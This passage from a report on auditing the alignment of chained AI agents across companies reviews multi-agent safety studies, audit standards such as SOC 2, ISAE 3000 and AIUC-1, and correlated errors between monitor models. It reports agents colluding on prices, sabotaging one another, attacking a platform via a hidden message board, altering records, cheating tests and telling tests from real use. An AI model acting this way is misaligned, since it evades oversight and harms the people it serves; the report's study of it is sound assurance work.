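The models in that study are now old, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current agents, but the problem with checking seems to have persisted. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer models and found that incorrect checking separated failed runs from successful ones better than any other category. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Newer studies also compare the same model alone and in a team, and examine agents that work for different people, neither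 of which Cemri and colleagues focused on.

### The same model alone and in a team

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made one of the most direct comparisons in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Working mainly at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten tasks required a business plan and were based on cases in which American regulators had acted against a company. One was to plan how a regional bank could increase its profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks required software, one to recommend news articles from a collection that included misinformation and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

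With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the business goals better than single agents did but followed Anthropic's published rules for its models less closely. In a sample of 74 business plans, an AI grader gave the single agents' plans an average ethics score of 0.85 out of 1 and the teams' plans 0.42. People who did not know which plans came from teams gave the single agents' plans 0.72 and the teams' plans 0.38. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but refusals explained only about 22% of the gap.

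The researchers then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Opus 4.5:

| Task | Teams' ethics shortfall, Opus 4.1 | Teams' ethics shortfall, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business plans | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two settings and left it unchanged in the third. An auditor who knew only that Opus 4.5 behaved better alone could not have predicted which settings would improve. The GPT models in the study showed little or no gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so their results show what can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

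Some teams are safer than a single agent, and others are less safe. In *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), Ying, Yan and colleagues gave 49 harmful requests to six models. Each model worked alone and then as a pair of agents, in which the first received the request and could pass work to the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully complied with 10 requests alone and 2 as a pair, because the first agent usually refused or removed the harmful part. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 15 requests alone and 38 as a pair.

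DeepSeek's figures probably exaggerate the effect of working in a pair. The first agent in each pair was under pressure to finish, such as a deadline, and the single agents were not. When the researchers removed that pressure, DeepSeek's count fell from 38 to 23. The grader also counted a request if the second agent did everything the first told it to do, and the first had sometimes removed the harmful part. Some of the 23 may therefore have been harmless.

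### Errors that nobody checks

If B's agent reports that a pump maker is on no sanctions list, A's agent can accept the report or search the lists itself. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents faced choices like this. The 488 scenarios mostly involved two to five agents, each working for a different person or organisation and holding documents that the others could not see. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

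The researchers found no case in these runs of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but one lead agent reported that four news outlets agreed after reading only the passages another agent had quoted. The researchers relied partly on automated tagging and may have missed a few checks, though they would probably have noticed if checking were common. They did not run the same tasks with single agents, so the results are evidence of how agents behave together, but not of how much worse they behave than they would alone.

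*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving single agents and teams the same tools and computing budget. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before the system combined them, compared with 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the results first.

Newer models are better at noticing that reports conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent chose routes using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%. The four reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them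 carefully. In the purchasing case, A's agent has only B's report on a supplier and would have to look elsewhere for a contradiction.

### One agent changing what another does

In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and those that showed the right one were spread among them, so the agents had to speak up and listen to each other. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models between 17% and 36%.

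The same thing could happen with vetting. If only B's agent knows that a pump maker changed its name last year, the group may discount that fact in favor of three clean search results under the new name. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Late corrections may not help much, since *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a belief was harder to remove from a group of agents than to keep out.

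Agents can pick up bad conduct as well as bad information. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* that agents did prohibited things in at most 5% of ordinary tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they took over another agent's unfinished, unsafe work. The researchers produced that unsafe work deliberately, so the figures do not show how often an agent would come across any. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents drifted towards anti-social behaviour by playing repeated three-player games with one another, without anyone supplying bad work.

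### Leaving the job to somebody else

When Shen and colleagues read the records of their agent teams, they often found that agents failed to catch what other agents missed. Manager agents divided the work into small tasks, and ethical limits tended to disappear when the managers did not write them into a task. Agents with narrow jobs ignored emails from agents that raised concerns, then stopped copying those agents in. In one news task, an agent asked another to approve a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The second agent had built a more balanced method itself but approved the request anyway.

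Reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work. Shen and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is another agent's job. They drew this explanation from reading transcripts and did not isolate it in an experiment.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found a similar problem among agents that served different people. They ran 77 scenarios with up to five models, comparing teams with coordinators. In a team, each user had their own agent, while a coordinator was a single agent that served everyone. In one set, 4 to 16 researchers had to share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 coordinators achieved 64% of the best possible result, and Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages achieved 30%. With the smaller Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

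As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. A coordinator sees every request at once, so the comparison reflects the harm from dividing information as well as responsibility. An agent chain has both problems, because A and B do not share their files with each other.

Other failures were a matter of timing. When agents placed group orders for food or travel, special requests, such as an early meal for a person on medication, had nearly always been sent to the agent in charge of the order. But that agent had the message in front of it when it placed the order in only 47–67% of cases. A log of sent messages would not have shown this problem. To find it, an auditor would have had to compare the log with what the agent had read before it acted.

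### Conflict and coordination nobody asked for

Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with two older models ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Each agent could have passed a test of rewriting software on its own, since the trouble began only when their instructions clashed.

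Agents can also cooperate when they should not. In a pricing game, Anthropic told between three and eight agents acting as sellers to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny without the channel, using a public list. Firms in a competitive market may also charge identical prices, so the private agreements are clearer evidence of cooperation than the matching prices.

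Shekkizhar and colleagues got a different result. In their markets, some models colluded almost every time the instructions suggested it, but none did so unprompted. The results may differ because they studied buyers with separate owners, while Anthropic studied sellers with identical costs and the same model developer. Either way, a test of one seller alone could not have revealed an agreement between sellers.

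Unwanted coordination has also happened outside planned experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and coordinated through a hidden message board. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and was using models that refused fewer requests, so this was not ordinary commercial use. Developers rarely test for such behaviour. Apart from some basic tests for Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

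### When another agent helps

Kim and colleagues found that the benefit of using a team of agents depends heavily on whether the work divides easily. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On tasks where each step depended on the last, every team design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. These patterns are only a rough guide, since the researchers' formula explained a little over a third of the variation in performance.

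Vetting a company is probably easy to split between agents. One could search sanctions lists while another traces who owns it, and neither needs to wait for the other. Negotiating a price may be harder to split, because each offer depends on the previous reply.

Agents that work together can also find more than agents that work separately. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, with a shared forum and instructions to review one another's findings. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked separately. However, the 45 agents used about four times as much computing and could search parts of the software that the others had been told to leave alone. In the parts that both groups could search, the two methods were about equally efficient. The 45 agents also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

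Teams of agents also do better when one agent is in charge. Cemri and colleagues raised one system's success rate by 9.4% by giving a single role the final say. In *Worse Together*, adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results of every team that shared a computing budget. In a similar task, teams had to fix and release software before a deadline. Those with a lead and a clear order of priority achieved 97% of the best possible result, compared with 92–93% for the single coordinator.

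A lead did not help with the group orders, where the problem was unread messages. A simple rule in the ordering software worked better. It blocked each order until the agent had read everything addressed to it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders, 73.1% honoured the special request with this rule and 45.5% without it.

Instructions can also help. In a simulated clinic with between 17 and 52 agents, Opus 5 teams successfully booked urgent patients 70.5% of the time. With instructions to book before ending a call, to act on information from relatives and not to send urgent patients elsewhere, they succeeded 95.3% of the time. The coordinator succeeded 84.3% of the time without those instructions, so the team's lead might shrink if both had them.

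Like the better reviewers, these fixes can stop the work. A rule can block an unread order, and a central agent can check results before combining them. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a security agent correctly flagged a piece of software as malicious, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. A second agent at A that double-checks B's verdicts would help little if the purchasing agent could still place the order.

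### How far laboratory teams resemble company chains

Few studies resemble a chain of agents that crosses company boundaries, and none of the experiments here joined agents sold by two different companies. Most of the teams of agents worked for one user towards one goal, often with the same model in every role. Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios come closest, because the agents had separate owners, private files and sometimes opposed interests. But one research group wrote every agent's instructions and ran the system that carried their messages, whereas in a real chain B writes its own instructions and can change them without asking A.

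Real chains could turn out better or worse than these experiments suggest. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike than its test agents did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models. They may therefore be less likely to make the same mistake at once. A and B also have a contract, and employees who can phone each other. But B has a commercial reason to play down its errors. Many experiments also use programming tasks, where errors surface quickly, as Reid and colleagues point out, while a wrong vetting verdict might go unnoticed until a regulator asks about it.

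It is also unclear how much of the bad behaviour the interaction causes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that none of the studies it reviews established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. In some teams, the interaction may only have exposed faults that the single-agent tests missed. The practical result for a customer is the same, because the tests failed to predict how the agents would behave together.

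Testing A's and B's agents together would avoid much of this problem if the testers score each agent separately. In one negotiation run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the seller's agent had told the buyer's agent something the seller had ordered it to keep private, and the researchers gave its conduct 4 out of 10.

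## What would a carved-out agent mean for alignment assurance?

A carve-out would limit an alignment claim to the agents the auditor examined. Provider A might show that its purchasing agent behaves well as long as partner B's vetting agent answers honestly, but this would not show that the whole chain pursues the manufacturer's goals. The gap matters less if B has its own evidence of how its agent behaves, and more if both agents run on the same model.

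### What an alignment claim needs

The claim "A's agent is aligned" is too vague to audit. "A's agent" could mean lab M's model, that model with A's instructions and tools, or everything involved in placing an order. An auditable claim needs a specified system, criteria for acceptable conduct, and evidence that the system meets those criteria.

An auditor has to settle these points before accepting the work. Under paragraph 24 of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's ISAE 3000, the auditor determines whether the subject is appropriate, whether suitable criteria exist and will be available to readers, and whether they can obtain the evidence. If one of these is missing and nobody can supply it, the auditor must refuse the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. An auditor who later finds the criteria unsuitable must consider withdrawing and, if they stay,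 cannot give a clean conclusion.

Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW, a British accountants' body, explains that relevant criteria help readers make decisions, and that complete criteria omit nothing that could affect the conclusion. No generally agreed criteria for alignment exist yet. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype that includes interview questions, a matrix for rating a system against best practices and a report template that draws on business accounting.

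A developer's description of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, is the closest thing to a ready-made list. Researchers can already test models against these documents. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. OpenAI tested its own models and found that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

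These documents have weaknesses as audit criteria. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found many cases in which principles contradicted each other or allowed several readings, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same conduct. The developer also writes the rules that auditors would use to judge it. *SpecEval* used developers' own models to judge how well 16 models followed their developers' statements, and still found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

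For the manufacturer, completeness is probably the bigger problem, because no developer's document mentions the manufacturer's spending limit. The manufacturer could write its own short list of requirements: the agent must stay within budget, never order from a company under sanctions, and never tell a pump maker how urgently the factory needs a pump. An auditor could probably assess the agent against that list. The resulting opinion would be much narrower than one that called the agent "aligned", but it may be more useful to somebody buying pumps.

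The choice of which system the opinion covers matters just as much. If A asks for an opinion on the whole chain but forbids any work on B, the auditor may expect to be unable to reach a conclusion, in which case paragraph 26 of ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to refuse the engagement. A carve-out avoids this because the opinion covers only a narrower claim, that A's agent meets the criteria provided that B's agent behaves as A assumes.

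That assumption is hard to write well. "B updates its sanctions lists daily" is precise enough for B's auditor to test, but "B's agent pursues the manufacturer's goals" is nearly as broad as the claim A wanted to prove. A would do better to assume something specific, such as that B's agent answers "no records" when it has none instead of guessing.

### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor could use four kinds of evidence about an agent. In *behavioural tests*, testers give it tasks and watch what it does. *Visible reasoning* is the text that many models write while working towards an answer. *Training records* describe the data and methods that shaped the model, and any later training and standing instructions that a company adds. Researchers can also *inspect the model's internals* by analysing the numbers inside it as it works.

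| Evidence | B included | B carved out, with its own report | B carved out, with no report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Tests of B's agent alone and joined to A's | Results for B's agent alone, if the report covers its conduct | B's replies to requests sent through A |
| Visible reasoning | As much as B receives and keeps | B's auditor's findings, if that auditor read it | Normally none |
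| Training records | B's instructions and any further training, but M's records only if M takes part | Perhaps whether B controlled changes | Whatever B and the model's developer publish |
| Model internals | Only if the holder of the model allows it | B's auditor's findings, if that auditor had access | None, unless A knows that B uses a publicly released model |

A carve-out limits behavioural tests less than other kinds of assurance. Without any help from B, A's auditor can send B's agent 300 companies whose status is already known and check its verdicts. The auditor cannot see what else the agent did while reaching each verdict, or whether B treats other customers' requests in the same way. If B has a report, its value depends on what it covers, because a SOC 2 report on security would normally contain no vetting tests. Good test results are also weaker evidence than they appear, since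 *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can tell tests from real use well above chance.

Visible reasoning is easier to lose. B's agent might approve a pump maker without searching the lists because the last five names were clean. If the verdict happens to be right, a behavioural test records a success. The agent's reasoning might reveal the shortcut, but the A2A protocol does not require B to send that reasoning to A. Even in an inclusive engagement, B can hand over only the reasoning that its model developer returns. This kind of evidence may also become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

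Including B helps little with the other two kinds. If B rents M's model, B can show an auditor its instructions and any further training it paid for, but M holds the original training records. M also holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), which researchers usually need to inspect the internals. A has the same problem with its own agent. The inclusive method would therefore add most to the tests and the reasoning, and much less to the rest unless M joined too.

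Complete evidence would still leave room for doubt, because the AuditBench investigator often missed planted behaviours even though it could question the model directly.

### What the gap leaves open

Most obviously, a carve-out means that nobody has tested what B's agent tends to do. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. A vetting agent with a similar habit might record a search as complete when the company register was offline. A has no tests that would reveal this, though there may be no reason to suspect B's agent of it.

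The gap also weakens A's evidence about its own agent. A's engineers may have tested it with short, tidy verdicts they wrote themselves. If B's agent sends three pages of argument, or urges A's agent to order before the price rises, A's agent is working in conditions the tests did not cover. Experiments on connected agents have found that one agent's messages can change what another does, so A's auditor cannot assume the old results still apply.

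B's agent can also break a rule that A's agent keeps. The manufacturer has forbidden A's agent to tell pump makers how urgently the manufacturer needs a pump, and A's agent never does. B's agent emails a pump maker to ask who owns the company, and mentions the delivery date that A's agent had passed on. A's agent would pass every test of the rule, yet the pump maker now knows it can charge more. The auditor could reword the rule to cover everyone who works on the order, but would then need evidence about B.

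### When two agents share a flaw

A might try to close the gap by having its own agent review B's verdicts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one advanced agent to monitor another. The review is much less useful if both agents run on M's model and tend to make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. One model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other a share p₂, while ρ measures how strongly their errors are correlated, with 0 meaning no correlation. The share of false claims that both accept is

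p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose A's agent wrongly accepts 10% of bad suppliers and B's agent wrongly accepts 5%. Then 0.5% of bad suppliers get past both agents if the agents' errors are uncorrelated, and 5% do if A's agent makes every error that B's agent makes.

Switching one agent to another developer's model has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 publicly released models on five sets of claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internals. With one kind of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the purchasing example, a fall of that size would reduce the share of bad suppliers that both agents accept from 2.9% to 2.2%. But if the replacement model wrongly accepts 8% of bad suppliers where the old one accepted 5%, the share returns to 2.9%.

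The measured benefit was just as modest. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, against 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second kind of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% against 8.4% for same-family pairs. A should probably give more weight to its reviewing agent's accuracy than to who made the model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. This agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, even when their developers differed. When one model graded the others, it overrated weaker models, especially those from its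 own developer.

Adding more reviewers does not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Asking the models again may not expose the mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT and Claude models shared a wrong answer, each model tended to give it consistently, though this is weak evidence because it comes from only 46 questions.

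An auditor can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. In a method also from Gorbett and colleagues, the auditor puts two opposite statements to both agents separately, such as "this company is on the list" and "this company is not on the list". If both agents accept both statements, they certainly share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the auditor cannot distinguish them from two agents that are right. The method detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers, so finding no shared errors would not show that the two agents have none.

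All of these studies measured wrong answers, mostly to questions of fact, and shared bad tendencies may not follow the same pattern. Even if both agents inherited a bad tendency from M's model, B's instructions might suppress it in B's agent. An auditor with access to both agents could run the same cases through each and count the failures they share. After a carve-out, A may not know which model B uses, so it would be safer for A to treat agreement between the two agents as weak evidence.

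### Which assurance level could a chain claim?

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much auditors can see and how much they must take on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests on several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
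| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, training and test logs, interviews across the company | That the parts they did not sample resemble those they did |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

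The January 2026 paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. The levels are for companies that train the most capable models, and the paper explicitly excludes companies that only build on other people's models. Applying the levels to A and B therefore goes beyond their intended scope, but it is useful because an auditor who uses them must state what remains unchecked.

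If M had an AAL-2 audit, A an AAL-1 audit and B none, the chain could not honestly claim any level. A could claim AAL-1 for its own agent and list its assumptions about B. Even AAL-2 audits of all three companies would not establish AAL-2 for the chain, because somebody would still have to examine the assembled chain. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against judging a whole from one part, and gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat but enables harm once software links it to a series of tools.

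AAL-1 for the chain looks achievable with B's cooperation. The auditors would need a few weeks with the joined agents and some internal information from each company. AAL-2 would be much harder, since all three companies would have to open their logs and let their staff answer questions. At AAL-3, auditors have the authority to examine any system, process or decision, so a partner that matters can't be carved out. If B's agent could pick agent C during a purchase, even an AAL-1 claim would have to exclude every order that involved C.

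Cost may limit assurance before the available methods do. The paper very roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. M could spread that cost over thousands of customers, but a small vetting company could not. An audit of one narrow agent might cost much less, because these estimates are for audits of the most advanced developers.

A level would also expire quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change materially. If B changes its model every six weeks, the chain's level could lapse just as often, and A would know only if B had agreed to tell it.

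### Checking only the model developer

Some people would say this makes the problem too complicated. They would argue that alignment is a property of the model, so one thorough check at M should cover every agent that runs on M's model, and B's place in the chain hardly matters.

There is a good deal of truth in this, since M's model shapes everything A's agent does and only M can open the training records and the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. If B also uses M's model, and A knows it, the audit of that model provides some evidence about the agent A carved out too.

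Testing once isn't enough, though, because developers keep releasing new versions. OpenAI's measure of compliance with its Model Spec fell from 89% for GPT-5 Thinking to 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The drop is small and may mean little, but nobody could have known that without testing the newer model.

An agent's conduct also depends on instructions that somebody can change after the check. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* reports that a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. The August 2025 version of xAI's risk framework described no measures to prevent unauthorised changes of that kind. xAI controlled both the model and the instructions, but in the purchasing chain, A and B write their own instructions, add tools and perhaps train the model further, and M's auditor would probably never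 see any of this. M also cannot test whether an agent obeys the manufacturer's rules about pump makers if M does not know those rules.

### Relying on permissions instead

A security engineer might object for the opposite reason, arguing that if permissions are strict enough, the inclinations of B's agent don't matter and A need not examine them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* supports part of this argument, since it accepts that strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. Permissions also work whether or not an agent can recognise a test. Where the manufacturer's own limits and checks hold, A needs much less evidence about B's agent.

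However, A can restrict only what B's agent does on A's systems. The agent runs on B's computers and may have access to email, company registers and the open web. In one of AISI's tests, an agent that was trying to cheat ran code on an outside service that the testers didn't control. This did no damage, but it suggests that a limit may cover less than its designers think.

Permissions also reveal little about what an agent does within them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock agents down after several broke out of tests in the summer of 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. The manufacturer's bank notices an oversized payment, but not a vetting report that is slightly too favorable to one pump maker.

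Evidence about permissions therefore supports a different claim, for instance that no order above €10,000 goes out whatever the agents try. Alignment assurance also concerns whether the agents pursue the manufacturer's goals within those limits. If B's agent always finds a reason to reject the cheaper of two sound suppliers, it stays within its permissions, but the manufacturer overpays on every order. The manufacturer might accept that risk when buying gaskets but want evidence about B's agent before buying the pump that cools a chemical reactor.

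## What do current schemes and rules require for partner agents?

None of the main schemes and rules that apply to AI agents expressly requires anyone to test a partner agent together with the agent that calls it. Some require a company to disclose or assess its suppliers, and EU law requires certain companies to write access rights into their contracts.

These duties produce different evidence. If provider A must disclose partner B, the manufacturer learns that B vets the pump suppliers. If A must contract for access, B has to agree in writing to share information or admit an auditor. If someone must test B's agent, they run cases through it and record the verdicts. A could name B in every report without any right to see B's records, and could hold that right for years without using it.

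The table compares six schemes and rules. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and DORA is an EU law on technology risk in financial companies.

| Scheme or rule | What it covers | Is a partner agent in scope? | Disclosure about the partner | Who tests the partner | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The provider's controls | Yes, if the provider depends on its controls | Its function and the controls the provider assumes | The service auditor, but only under the inclusive method | In use, voluntary; revisions proposed |
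| AIUC-1 | One agent and its controls | The connection to it is | Nothing specific | No clear duty on anyone | In use, voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Yes, as a supplier | Nothing specific | No clear duty on anyone | In use, voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | High-risk AI systems | Yes, if such a system uses it | Some details, for authorities | The system's provider, as part of the whole | Original start August 2026; delay proposed |
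| DORA | Financial companies' technology suppliers | Yes, if an important service depends on it | The provider tells the financial company | The financial company may inspect | Since January 2025 |
| Singapore's agent framework | Companies that deploy agents | Yes | Recommends clear responsibilities | The deploying company | Published January 2026, voluntary |

### SOC 2 and its two drafts

If B is a subservice organisation, A's managers already have to describe its work and, for a carve-out, list the complementary subservice organisation controls (CSOCs). No current criterion specifically requires them to say that B's service is an AI agent, though a description that hid this could well mislead readers.

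The AICPA proposed new Trust Services criteria on 28 October 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft adds "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated output, training data and automated decisions. A point of focus is something to consider when judging whether a company meets a criterion, not a criterion itself. In 2022, the AICPA revised the points of focus but not the criteria (EY, 2022). It now also proposes to merge, remove and rewrite criteria.

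The additions would mostly improve the examination of A. A's auditor might, for example, test for prompt manipulation by checking how A's software handles instructions hidden in a vetting report from B. But none of the new subjects Umesh lists concerns subservice organisations or CSOCs, and none would give the auditor access to B.

KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* lists "vendor ecosystems" among the places where a company's use of AI may matter to a SOC examination. An auditor who acted on this would at least find out which of A's suppliers use agents. KPMG also expects the new criteria to apply only to SOC 2 and SOC 3.

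The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, so the manufacturer may not see a report based on them before 2028 unless A adopts them early.

A separate draft from November 2026 may matter more for partner agents. It revises the criteria for describing a service organisation's system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Those criteria determine what A has to tell its readers about B, so adding a requirement to identify suppliers' agents would help the manufacturer even if the auditor's tests stayed the same.

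### The AICPA's joint offering with AIUC

An auditor can complete a SOC 2 examination without observing an agent perform a task. In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops AIUC-1, announced a certification that goes further. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification is still a pilot, and Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch should come in early 2027.

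AIUC-1 has been available on its own since mid-2025, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. AIUC describes how certification works in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Accredited outside auditors assess the controls around a particular agent system, and AIUC tests the system itself. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. KPMG (2026) reports that aIQ Capture, an AI platform it developed, went through more than 900 technical tests when it was certified.

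The standard divides its controls into "shoulds" and "mays". Several of the "shoulds" affect A's dealings with other companies:

| Requirement | What A should do | Effect in the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| E006 | Assess foundation and upstream model providers before approving them | Covers lab M |
| E009 | Log connections, sessions and data exchanges with third parties | A has a record of its calls to B |
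| B006 | Restrict the agent to authorised services | A can stop its own agent from calling strangers, but not B's agent |
| B008 | Authenticate callers and protect data in transit | A's and B's agents can confirm each other's identity |
| D004 | Have outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months | Testers check whether A's agent exceeds its authority |

B does not clearly belong in this list. E006 is titled "Conduct vendor due diligence", but its text concerns foundation and upstream model providers, whereas B sells vetting. A careful auditor might still expect A to assess B. Read literally, however, the standard requires A to log its calls to B but does not clearly require A to find out whether B's agent is any good.

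Some of the optional controls address agent chains more directly. A company may publish a card for each agent, listing its declared tools and permissions. It may prevent an agent from silently inheriting the wider permissions of the agent that called it, which would help if B's agent passed work to agent C. It may also document which responsibilities belong to the platform and which to the company deploying the agent, much as a SOC report lists CUECs.

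C012 may be the most useful requirement for the manufacturer. It requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for high-risk outputs defined in the company's own list of risks. If A put "recommends a supplier under sanctions" on that list, the experts would have to test whether they could make it happen. The results would cover B's agent only if the experts connected A's agent to B's live service rather than an imitation of it. C012 does not specify which they should use.

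Changes at B are another weak point. AIUC-1 requires A to decide which changes to its own system need formal approval. Its examples are a new choice of model and a 10% change in test performance. If B replaces its model, A has not changed its own system, so it would have to notice the effect in its own test results.

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Even a recent retest may be out of date if B changes its model every six weeks, since B would change it about twice between tests.

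AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. For SOC 2, by contrast, the AICPA writes the criteria and independent accounting firms issue the opinions. Outside auditors assess the controls for AIUC-1, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in third-party assurance, and it warned the FSB that depending on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". AIUC-1 could create the same problem if most companies that sell agents hold its certificate.

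AIUC also told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured and controlled a particular use properly. A certificate for A's agent would therefore not show whether the manufacturer's spending limit was switched on.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of suppliers

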